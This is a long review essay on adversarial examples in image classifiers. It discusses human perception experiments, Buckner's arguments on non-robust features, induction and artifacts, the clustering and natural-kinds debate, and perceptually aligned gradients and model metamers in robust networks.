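In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues asked 38 people to classify pictures by pressing one of two buttons. The choice was between cat and dog in some sessions, and between spider and snake or broccoli and cabbage in others. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast noise. People then had a little over two seconds to answer. With so little time, they make mistakes even on ordinary photographs, so a weak influence on their answers could be detectable.

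Gradients can't be computed through a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to fool neural networks would transfer to people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, adding a layer in front of each that blurs the outer parts of the image, roughly as the eye does. For the main test they kept only the images that fooled all ten. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit of 8/255. People could notice such a change, but with unlimited time they generally still gave the original label.

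A perturbation this large might cause mistakes just by making the picture worse. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the amount of noise the same but stops it lining up with the picture. When they tested two networks that the attack hadn't used, the flipped perturbations changed the answers on at most 1.5% of images. People were less accurate with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and picture group. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.

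The flipped control doesn't rule out that the real perturbation hides the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one leaves them visible. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 new people and no time limit, and the error rate was still 13.5% with the real perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They concede that hidden features could explain some of the original effect.

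Elsayed and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem. They showed people a picture of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed by 40/255 toward "dog" or "cat", and people had to choose between those two answers. Hiding part of an airplane doesn't make it more like a dog than a cat. In all three groups, people chose the class the attack had aimed at significantly more than half the time. The effect was clear when they answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly.

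The perturbations swayed forced choices, though there is less evidence that they changed what people saw. Viewers who only glimpsed one altered spider often took it for a snake, but the images didn't generally fool people who could look for longer. The perturbations were also large enough to see, which is a problem for the argument about natural properties because it concerns changes that people can't see.

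### Guessing the label a machine would give

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess the machine's answers. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total, and each picture stayed on the screen until the participant responded. Five experiments used the unrecognizable images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. The others used handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface texture.

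Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated the average share of pictures on which people agreed with it:

| Pictures | Task | People analysed | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
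|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | Match one label to 8 pictures | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
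| Altered digits | Choose among 9 digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects | Network's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and about 37% would get exactly one, so the method would report that $26 + 37/2 \approx 45\%$ agreed with the network. The real participants did much better than that, but none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures.

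Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape. One of the evolved images, for example, contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". People can easily pick "volcano" if the other labels are random, but not if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain a glowing orange curve. The study used ten such images with four labels each, so guessing would give 25% agreement with the network. The 100 people who saw random alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time, and another 100 who saw the confusable alternatives agreed 28.5% of the time. The network had chosen each label from all 1,000 ImageNet classes with more than 99% confidence.

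The agreement also disappeared with other pictures. When Dujmović and colleagues made new images that looked like static, people matched them to the network's labels no better than chance, both overall and for every individual image. They also tested 20 pictures on which ten networks mostly agreed, with confusable alternative labels. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time.

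This last figure is below chance, which suggests that agreement depends heavily on the alternative labels offered. The experimenters picked these by eye, so some probably fitted the picture better than the network's own label did. Zhou and Firestone's random labels make agreement easier. Both sets of results are consistent with people seeing some of the cues the network uses but finding that those cues fit many classes, whereas the network assigns only one.

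Most of these cues were visible, so the experiments provide little evidence about changes that people can't see. Zhou and Firestone mention a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a tiny change to every pixel. They doubt that people could see a gibbon in it, given the limits of human eyesight and computer screens. The change is smaller than one step on the 256-level scale, so an ordinary image file can't store it. If they are right, people's failure to respond to such a pattern reflects the limits of their eyesight rather than how they classify what they see.

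Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight can't be the main explanation. The same evolutionary method produced some pictures that people could match to the label and some that they couldn't, and nothing suggests that only the ones they couldn't match depend on details too fine to see. Other attacks recolour an object or turn it to an odd angle, which everyone can see. This is a good reply for visible patterns, but it leaves open whether people would use the patterns in a perturbation of 8/255 or less if they could see them.

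### Small changes with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of this size, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, made by attacking six networks together. Online participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, such as an omelette, so any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations.

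They ran three experiments with this method, which differed in how they made the pair:

| The two versions of the photograph | People | Choices in the direction the networks predict |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
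| Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same object perturbed toward "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

The percentages are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets, and guessing gives 50%. The classes also included dogs, birds and bottles. The effect was reliable for every class tested and grew with the budget. It was present even at 2/255, where the difference from guessing was about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants.

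The first two designs leave room for other explanations. A perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like for a network might just sharpen the picture. In the second design, the flipped perturbations looked less distorted to people than the real ones, although a control experiment suggested that people weren't choosing by distortion. The third design is stronger because people chose differently from the same pair depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, which a fixed difference in quality couldn't explain. But asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is nearly nonsensical, and people may have interpreted the question in different ways.

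Even tiny perturbations sway forced choices when people can take as long as they want, but they don't seem to change what people see. People made relatively few errors when naming the object in a single altered image, even with perturbations as large as 16/255. As for detection, Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study by Han and colleagues (2019), in which the early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. That difference is necessary for people to respond to the adversarial pattern, but it doesn't show that they use the pattern to recognize anything.

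Another experiment hints that people may respond to faint pieces of shape in the perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations of size 16/255 with convolutional networks and vision transformers, and asked 396 people which of two altered images looked more like the target class. People preferred the images from the transformers by about 0.9 standard deviations. Those perturbations contained more edges, often lined up with edges in the photograph, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edge strength (0.16). If people are responding to pieces of shape, that would fit what Springer and colleagues call entangled features, which are small parts of patterns that people already recognize, better than it would fit patterns unrelated to anything people see.

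Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They don't think the networks' design explains the overlap, because perturbations from transformers influenced people at least as much as those from convolutional networks, which are more like the visual cortex.

### How to compare a person with a network

At the smallest budget in the third design, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network that hadn't been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. One interpretation is that a viewer responds to the perturbation on some trials and guesses on the rest. People would then be responding on 4% of trials, since guesses would be right on half of the other 96% ($4 + 48 = 52\%$), and the network on about 71%. Some of the gap comes from people who weren't paying attention, but Veerabadran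 and colleagues consider this a minor factor. They put more weight on differences in experience and design. For example, people learn from a richer world than a set of photographs, use their eyes for much more than naming objects, and have brains in which signals run backward as well as forward.

It matters that the attackers hadn't used this network. In the usual attack, they know every weight and can fit the image to that one network, which nobody can do to a person. It is therefore unfair to compare a network's failure under an attack fitted to it with a person's unchanged response to the same image. Experiments that show people perturbations made for networks also probably underestimate how easily someone with full access to a person's brain could mislead them.

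The closest anyone has come, in the work that Veerabadran and colleagues review, is an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2020). They trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter images toward a chosen category. The changes influenced monkeys and people as predicted, but they were not subtle. There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have their own adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues (2019) argue that any classifier that makes some mistakes on noisy images will have them if the images have enough dimensions. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with unlimited time are more robust than networks, or just as vulnerable to perturbations that networks can't help us find.

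Comparing people with networks that were not used to make the perturbations avoids the problem of access, and the gap is still large. On the images that Elsayed and colleagues made, the accuracy of two such networks was between 6% and 17%, while human accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these networks, because they learned from the same ImageNet photographs as the attacked ones and receive pixel values directly, whereas people look at a screen. Both differences make it easier for perturbations made with other networks to mislead them.

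For the argument about natural properties, though, perturbations borrowed from networks seem to be the right test, because the question is whether people use the patterns that networks have in common. Nakkiran fitted perturbations to one network while keeping ten others unaffected, and they didn't fool even a new network of the same design. Similarly, if someone could fit a perturbation to one person's brain, its success might depend on quirks of that brain and would tell us little about what people and networks share.

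### Whether the network might be right

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the comparisons are often unfair in another way. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he describes a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. He takes his examples from animal psychology, where researchers have tested children on a parent's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then attributed the difference in scores to intelligence. He argues that critics of neural networks make similar mistakes.

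With unrecognizable images, for instance, the network has to choose one of its labels, while people can say the picture shows nothing. Zhou and Firestone had pointed out that people distinguish looking like a thing from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Buckner suggests that a network may be right about the resemblance but have no way to express this distinction, which its designers never trained it to do. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find the distinction hard. He cites Zhou and Firestone's results, along with those of Elsayed and colleagues, which he calls "still-controversial", as evidence that a network's response to these images is less alien than it looks.

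But a person can respond weakly in the same direction as a network and still sort images differently. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". The score adds a visible part, which is $1$ for a photograph of a dog, to a faint part, which an attacker can set to $-0.1$ or $+0.1$. A network that multiplies the faint part by 40 gives the two versions scores of $-3$ and $5$, so it calls the first a cat and the second a dog. A person who multiplies the faint part by $0.1$ gives them scores of $0.99$ and $1.01$. If the person's score varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 0.28, they will agree with the network about which version looks more like a cat 52% of the time, but they will call either version a dog more than 99.9% of the time.

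In this example the person and the network use the same property, so step four is false as stated. They still group the altered photographs differently, because they give the property very different weights. The paired experiments can't show this, since they cancel out the visible object in order to measure the faint signal. The human results therefore weaken the claim that networks use properties that people don't use at all, but they leave the difference in similarity structure mostly intact, at least for ordinary networks. (Perturbations made with robust networks can change what people report.)

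In his second argument, Buckner accepts that people and networks differ but asks why the network should be the one that is wrong. He relies on Ilyas and colleagues' finding that non-robust features predict the class of new photographs. If people ignore these features only because their eyes or minds are less acute, then a network that uses them is making good use of evidence. He compares this with AlphaFold, a neural-network system that had outperformed human specialists at predicting the shapes of folded proteins. Nobody would ask scientists to discard its predictions just because they rest on patterns too intricate for people to follow. He sees no way to reject such patterns in general without assuming that the human way of sorting is the standard.

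This is a good defence of using the pattern on ordinary photographs, but a less convincing defence of the verdict on an adversarial example, because the attacker has changed the pattern so that it no longer goes with the class. If the network answers "cat" for an altered photograph of a dog, it is wrong about what was in front of the camera, however reasonable its method. The true class of an altered image is hard to define, since the image is no longer a photograph of any real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues assume that a small perturbation leaves the class unchanged. Buckner's conclusion is also fairly modest: these verdicts don't show that the network's intelligence is fake. The pattern's predictive success doesn't show whether it belongs to dogs or to the way people make pictures of dogs, a question Buckner treats separately in his work on artifacts.

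## Buckner's argument about induction and artifacts, 2020

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asked whether we would have any good reason to reject a pattern that people can't see if a network used it to predict the class of new photographs well. He argued that our own sense of similarity doesn't give us a good reason. But the pattern might still be a by-product of how the network processes images, and he proposed some tests for finding out. Later that year he published a shorter version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with one of the tests replaced.

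### A different starting point

The argument builds on Quine's answer to the grue puzzle, that we project green because natural selection gave us a sense of similarity that fits the world. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some non-robust features predict the class of photographs that the network has never processed.
2. The human sense of similarity passes over these features, so they are not natural in Quine's sense.
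3. Quine's defence of that sense is pragmatic. Tracking green things helped our ancestors to survive, which gives us some reason to trust the properties we notice. It doesn't show that the properties we fail to notice are unprojectible.
4. Quine also expected mature sciences to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity" and keep whichever properties appear in their best-confirmed theories.
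5. So if scientists could predict and control more by following non-robust features, a follower of Quine should accept them.

Buckner suggested that networks could give science a different starting point for induction, one that depends less on human ancestry and eyesight. His main example is protein folding. On its first entry in a prediction competition, AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Those models rest on principles that biochemists can grasp, such as the idea that a chain settles into a low-energy shape. Later work suggested that networks may succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complicated patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner supposed, only for the sake of argument, that these fingerprints resemble non-robust features. If they do, the sensitivity that makes image classifiers vulnerable might also make other networks good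 at science.

Step 3 seems right, but our sense of similarity has been tested more widely than the network's. Natural selection tested ours over many generations and in many environments, while Ilyas and colleagues tested non-robust features mainly on photographs collected in the same way as the training set. Such a test set is a bit like extra emeralds found before $t$, which wouldn't count against "grue" either. So the evidence supports using the pattern on photographs of that type, but it doesn't yet put the pattern on a par with green.

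Step 2 is weaker than it looks because Buckner gets it from definitions. In the preprint, "non-robust" means incomprehensible to humans. In the journal version, he derives the same conclusion from the definition of an adversarial attack, which changes the network's classification but not ours. However, a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense can still be visible to people, and if Springer and colleagues are right about noses and whiskers, we use some of these features to judge similarity, though we give them little weight. Step 2 may be true of other non-robust features, but someone would have to show it for each type.

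Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning, as a formal method of induction, needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. For an image classifier, those resources include the choice of photographs, the architecture and, most importantly, the labels. A network trained to output "dog" is given our grouping of animals, so the different starting point affects only the cues it finds for that grouping.

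### Signal, noise and artifact

Researchers had mostly treated non-robust features either as noise, meaning accidents of the training set that the network had memorized, or as signal, meaning real patterns in the things photographed. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues count against noise as the whole explanation. Buckner argued that the features could still be artifacts rather than signal. He defines artifacts as systematic, reproducible patterns created by interactions between our instruments and the world. They can predict something about the world without being properties of the thing we are observing.

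A pattern can predict well without belonging to the scene, as lens flares show. When strong light reflects around inside a camera lens, bright discs or streaks appear in the photograph. They carry information about where the lamp or the sun is and how bright it is, so a program could use them to make good predictions. But there were no discs in front of the camera, and their appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Lens flares don't fool us because we know what causes them, but nobody has comparable knowledge about most of the patterns in a neural network.

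Human perception produces useful artifacts too. When Buckner lived in Germany, he often cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads slowly across the field of vision. He never had one anywhere else in the country. During that time, an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

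His most technical example, the overshoot in Fourier series, comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between $-1$ and $+1$, the sum is

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\frac{\sin 5x}{5}+\cdots\right).$$

Close to each jump, the sum rises above the true value before settling down. With five waves it peaks at about 1.18, one-twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves the peak is only one five-hundredth of a cycle away, but its height is still about 1.18. The peak is therefore reliable evidence of where the jump is but misleading evidence of the signal's value, which it overstates by 18%. Non-robust features could be similar, if they predict which label a photograph has but give no information about the animal in it.

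Buckner uses the remaining example to argue against dismissing every pattern that we can't see. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird's plumage may look dull to us but have striking contrasts for a potential mate. Those contrasts help to explain the mating display, and it would be odd to call them artifacts of the bird's eye merely because our eyes can't detect them. A network might similarly respond to real patterns that only "alien" perception can pick up. For Buckner, then, neither people's failure to see a pattern nor its predictive success is evidence about whether it is an artifact.

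### An artifact for one purpose and not for another

Engineers often define an artifact as an unwanted pattern that processing has introduced. On that definition, what counts as an artifact depends on what someone wants. J.J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, 721 by one fan's count, to suggest a future too bright for the camera to contain, so for his purpose they were not artifacts. A viewer could still mistake one for a phaser beam.

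The journal version gives the example of doctors applying a Fourier series to a recording of a patient's heart. If they want to know how often the heart beats, the overshoot may help, because it emphasizes the sharp changes between phases of the beat. If they want the signal's voltage to calibrate a pacemaker, reading it off the overshoot could be a serious mistake. Doctors who understand where the overshoot comes from can use it in the first case and correct for it in the second.

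This gives two definitions of an artifact, one about where a pattern comes from and one about whether anybody wants it. Buckner knows that a pattern can meet one definition but not the other, and says that the concept is surprisingly difficult to define. His discussion of a notorious photograph of a dress illustrates a problem with the definition by origin. Some people saw the dress as blue and others as gold, depending on what lighting their visual systems assumed. If every pattern that results from an interaction between an observer's processing and the world is an artifact, then perceived colours seem to be artifacts, including the green of emeralds. But green is the standard example of a property that supports good inductions, and Buckner treats the bird's extra colours as real. So the origin of a pattern can't be enough to separate artifacts from signal.

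Whether a pattern used by an image classifier is an artifact seems to depend on what the classifier is for. Imagine that a website compresses all its dog pictures in one way and all its cat pictures in another. A program that sorts uploads to that website can use the compression pattern, but a zoologist who wants to know what dogs have in common can't. Where the pattern came from, however, doesn't depend on the classifier's purpose.

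### Three ways to test a pattern

The preprint proposes three strategies, which Buckner expects to work only in combination.

*Tracing the cause.* Researchers should sort non-robust features into types and find out which design choices produce each type. There is a good precedent. The pictures from early image-generating networks often had a grainy checkerboard texture. Researchers traced it to an interaction between the data and the size of the steps in which the network moved a filter across the image, and then found ways to reduce it. Buckner takes Goh's ensembles and containments as a first attempt at sorting features into types. He compares containments to grue, because they join a useful property to an irrelevant one and a better feature could always replace them. Ensembles, he thinks, may be worth keeping, perhaps as something like a texture that we can't recognize. (He describes an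 ensemble as robust once its parts are combined, but in Goh's account it stays fragile, so a network that keeps its ensembles keeps some of its vulnerability too.)

*Triangulation.* Sociologists don't fully trust any one survey method, so they often ask the same question in several very different ways and give more weight to an answer that keeps coming up. Machine-learning researchers could do the same by training many kinds of model on the same data. A pattern that all the models detect is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. But researchers who don't know which design choices produce a pattern won't know which ones to vary, so this strategy depends on the first.

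Buckner's intervention test draws on an idea from Plato's *Sophist*, often paraphrased as "to be is to have causal power". A drug that stopped his aura would have changed nothing else about the forest, which is a good sign that the aura was not one of the forest's properties. If biochemists could use an interaction fingerprint to work out how much of certain helper molecules to add to produce a particular fold, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is real. He thinks that requiring successful intervention in every science may be too strict, and that some sciences could settle for a pattern that holds up in many different situations.

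In the journal version, Buckner replaced the intervention test with a proposal about explanation. Being easy to grasp is only one virtue of an explanation. Others include precision, factual accuracy, fit with background theory and not depending too much on background conditions. Scientists could accept an explanation that is harder to grasp in return for gains in the other virtues, though some philosophers think that an explanation has to give us a feeling of understanding, and features that we can never grasp probably won't do that. The proposal is sensible advice about when to use an inscrutable feature, but it doesn't help much with finding out whether the feature is an artifact, so dropping the intervention test seems like a real loss.

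### What the tests show about photographs

Since 2020, Crawford and colleagues' measurements and the work on superposition have made some progress in tracing how networks become sensitive to a pattern. They don't explain where a predictive pattern in a photograph comes from, which could be the animal, the camera, the resizing or the way a website stores its files. Nobody seems to have traced a non-robust feature of a photograph classifier to its source, as researchers did with the checkerboards.

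Triangulation has given a more definite result. The patterns reappear in networks with different architectures, but Li and colleagues found them much less useful under training objectives that use no labels. By Buckner's standard, this is some evidence that the patterns are artifacts of the training objective.

However, triangulation can also miss a real pattern that only one instrument detects. If we had relied on people, dogs and ordinary cameras to study the bird's plumage, we would have wrongly concluded that it had no extra colours. We would have needed an instrument that measures the light more finely. A network that learns without labels may similarly discard a faint pattern that does correlate with dogs.

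Comparing networks can also miss an artifact that they all share. Every network in these comparisons learned from the same photographs. If the cameras or file formats left a trace that correlates with the class, different networks could agree about it perfectly. To expose it, researchers would have to photograph the same kinds of object again with different equipment. Existing tests on newly collected and damaged images go only a little way toward this.

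The intervention test is the hardest to apply. An adversarial attack changes the pattern and the network's verdict, but the dog is still a dog. This doesn't show that the pattern is like Buckner's aura, because ears would fail the same test. Dogs have the ears they do because they are dogs, so giving a dog a cat's ears, in a photograph or by surgery, wouldn't turn it into a cat. We can't expect to change what an animal is by changing a cue to what it is, even an excellent one. The test suits protein folding better, because there scientists are looking for something that helps to produce the shape.

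We could adapt it by intervening on the causes of the pattern instead. We would photograph a dog, then a cat of the same colour in the same place, using the same camera and file format. Then we would photograph the dog again with a different camera and compress the file differently. If the pattern changes only with the animal, it is probably signal. If it changes only with the equipment, it is an artifact, and the original photographs must have paired animals with equipment in some regular way. A pattern that depends on both would fall somewhere in between. Ilyas and colleagues and their critics altered stored images, not animals or cameras, so we can't tell from their experiments which of these is true.

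### Can an algorithm find natural kinds?

Few philosophers seem to have replied to Buckner directly by 2026. One who did, David Watson, mentioned his suggestion in passing and considered it intriguing but underdeveloped. Watson also took part in a debate about a closely related question, whether an algorithm can discover natural kinds without being given the categories. This is relevant because the labels given to image classifiers were one reason to doubt that they have a different starting point from ours.

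The debate is about clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled data into groups. In *k-means*, a common one, the user chooses a number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm looks for the $k$ centres that minimise the total squared distance from each item to its nearest centre. Another type, hierarchical clustering, divides the data into ever smaller groups, so a user can stop at "dogs and cats" or go on to breeds. According to Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Watson claimed that we learn to identify natural kinds by using clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". He meant this to apply to brains as well as computers. But he rejected the stronger idea that natural kinds just are whatever such algorithms would find under ideal conditions, because some kinds might be impossible for any algorithm to find.

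Tom Sterkenburg objected that someone has to give a clustering algorithm a measure of distance before it can start, and that this choice determines the grouping. Quine's marsupial mouse illustrates this. Suppose we describe three animals by their body length in centimetres and by whether they have a pouch, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An ordinary mouse is $(8, 0)$, a marsupial mouse is $(10, 1)$ and a kangaroo is $(100, 1)$. The two mice are about 2 apart, while the marsupial mouse is 90 from the kangaroo, so k-means with two groups puts the mice together. If we count a pouch as 1,000 instead of 1, the two mice are about 1,000 apart, the marsupial mouse is still 90 from the kangaroo, and the algorithm puts the marsupials together. The algorithm worked correctly both times, and it produced the zoologist's grouping the second time only because we had given the pouch enough weight.

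Sterkenburg's other objection was that clustering lacks clear criteria of success. Unlike a classifier trained on labels, a clustering algorithm has no list of correct answers against which we can count its mistakes. He also pointed to a mathematical proof that no clustering algorithm can satisfy a short list of plausible requirements all at once.

According to Mollema, Watson (2023) answered in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* that nobody thinks all clustering algorithms identify natural kinds, since many produce bizarre groups, and that the question is whether some can. He argued that denying this because people choose the distance measure would mean treating that choice as separate from the algorithm. Supervised learning also depends on choices about what to minimize, so the same reasoning would leave hardly anything of the idea of an algorithm. We can test a clustering's success,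 he argued, by checking whether the groups stay the same when we resample the data and whether they carry over to new cases. He had meant all along that clustering, or something very much like it, is essential to any attempt to identify natural kinds.

This rescues the claim by making it weaker. In *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from HLRS, a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, the writer jokes about hoping to be using the algorithms that do. The joke points to a practical problem, since if only some algorithms identify natural kinds, we still need another way to tell which.

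Mollema thinks that both sides went too far. He argues against Sterkenburg that which groupings are natural kinds is an empirical question, and that an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists get closer to the answer or explain how people sort things. He argues against Watson that human sorting mostly doesn't find natural kinds. People use "water" for various liquids that often contain much besides H₂O, and the things an everyday word covers are generally linked by overlapping resemblances. So he would drop the word "natural" and say only that we identify *kinds* by something like clustering.

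Watson's reply seems right about what an algorithm is, but Sterkenburg's first objection matters more for Buckner's argument. A clustering algorithm works without labels but still needs a distance measure, which plays the role that Quine's prior spacing of qualities plays for an animal. People chose the photographs, the architecture and the training objective for every network in the dispute over non-robust features. A network's starting point may well differ from ours, but people supplied much of it, usually without considering which properties they were making easy to learn. Their influence does not make the patterns a network finds unreal.

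## What people see in images made from robust networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify an image and its slightly altered copies the same way. A network could learn this and still judge the similarity of all other images differently from people. To find out how much the training also makes the network's other judgments resemble ours, researchers mostly use a robust network to make or change an image, then check what people see in it or how neurons respond to it.

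### Gradients and reconstructions

The first hint came from the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one number for each pixel value, so we can rescale it and view it as a picture. For an ordinary network the picture looks like noise, but Tsipras and colleagues found that for an adversarially trained network it follows edges and other parts of the object that matter to people. Until then, researchers had needed extra processing to get anything readable from a network's gradients.

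Two later papers suggest that this comes from robustness in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, changed images step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the result is generally a grainy version of the original image, but with an adversarially trained one it resembles the chosen class. They got similar results with randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, which takes the most common answer across many noisy copies of an image.

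*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured the effect by comparing each network's gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which a small change would make the image more typical of its dataset. The comparison used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, computed from the layers of an image network adjusted to fit human judgments. The match improved as the networks became more robust, but on small ImageNet pictures it declined again, along with accuracy, in excessively robust networks.

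None of this work used human subjects. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust networks being closer to human vision rested mostly on researchers' own visualizations, and that a proper test would need human subjects.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed one photograph until a network's internal vector for it matched the vector for a second photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used the same step to build their robust dataset. With a robust network, the result looked like the second photograph, but with an ordinary network it still looked nearly identical to the first, although its vector almost matched the second's.

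This could be a trivial consequence of adversarial training, which makes the network keep its internal vector nearly the same when the image changes slightly. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the first photograph could change. In the ordinary network, small changes were enough to match the second photograph's vector. In the robust network, the match stayed poor until the limit was much larger than the one used in training, so training against small changes had affected the network's response to large ones. The reconstructions also resembled their targets when the targets came from classes absent from the training set.

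In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) later trained a second network to turn another network's internal vectors back into images. The second network reconstructed images better from a robust network's vectors than from an ordinary network's.

### Model metamers

Two lights can differ physically and still look the same colour, because they produce the same response in the eye's three types of colour receptor. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Similarly, a *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same internal response in a network as a given photograph, but can otherwise look like anything.

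Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended a method from an earlier conference paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. They made the images as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record all the numbers, $A$, at one chosen stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise, run it through the network, and call its numbers at that stage $A'$.
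3. Change the pixel values slightly in the direction that lowers the mismatch, $\|A-A'\|/\|A\|$, and repeat this 24,000 times.
4. Keep the image only if its match is much better than the match between random pairs of natural images, and if the network gives it the same label as the photograph.

Each stage of a network computes its output only from the stage before, so later stages can't recover a difference between two images once an earlier stage has lost it. Early stages lose little, so a metamer that matches a photograph at an early stage looks much like it. Late stages can lose a great deal, and researchers can test whether people need that information by asking them to recognize the metamers.

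Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as chairs, bears and bicycles. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of noise, and then picked one of 16 icons. They scored about 89% or better on the photographs, where guessing would give about 6%. Their recognition of metamers from ten ordinary networks fell from stage to stage, to near chance at the last ones. Many metamers from late stages looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as the photographs.

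Training with labels didn't explain the problem, since networks trained without them gave much the same result. Ordinary networks tend to rely on texture more than people do, but training on images with altered textures, which reduces this tendency, didn't help either. Networks that identify spoken words had the same problem, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks of different designs, and people recognized metamers from all of them significantly better than metamers from the ordinary versions. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. For AlexNet, people recognized final-stage metamers from the network trained on random changes no better than chance. They recognized final-stage metamers from the adversarially trained version about as well as metamers from the third of eight stages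 in the randomly trained one. But in every robust network, people still recognized late metamers less well than photographs. The scores also overstate how recognizable the metamers are, because people chose from only 16 options and could sometimes pick the right icon for a badly distorted image.

More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Across 26 networks of all kinds, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

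A network fails a robustness test if it responds differently to two images that look the same to people, and it fails a metamer test if it responds identically to two images that look different to people. For example, a classifier that computed only the average brightness of an image would keep most of its answers under attack, because changing every pixel value by up to 8/255 moves the average by at most 8/255. But it would fail the metamer test, because it would respond identically to any photograph and a uniform grey square of the same average brightness.

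### Oddities that networks don't share

Feather and colleagues then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other networks generally misclassified metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50, much as people did. They classified metamers from adversarially trained networks more accurately. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, other networks' accuracy on a stage's metamers correlated strongly with people's accuracy. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what each ordinary network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

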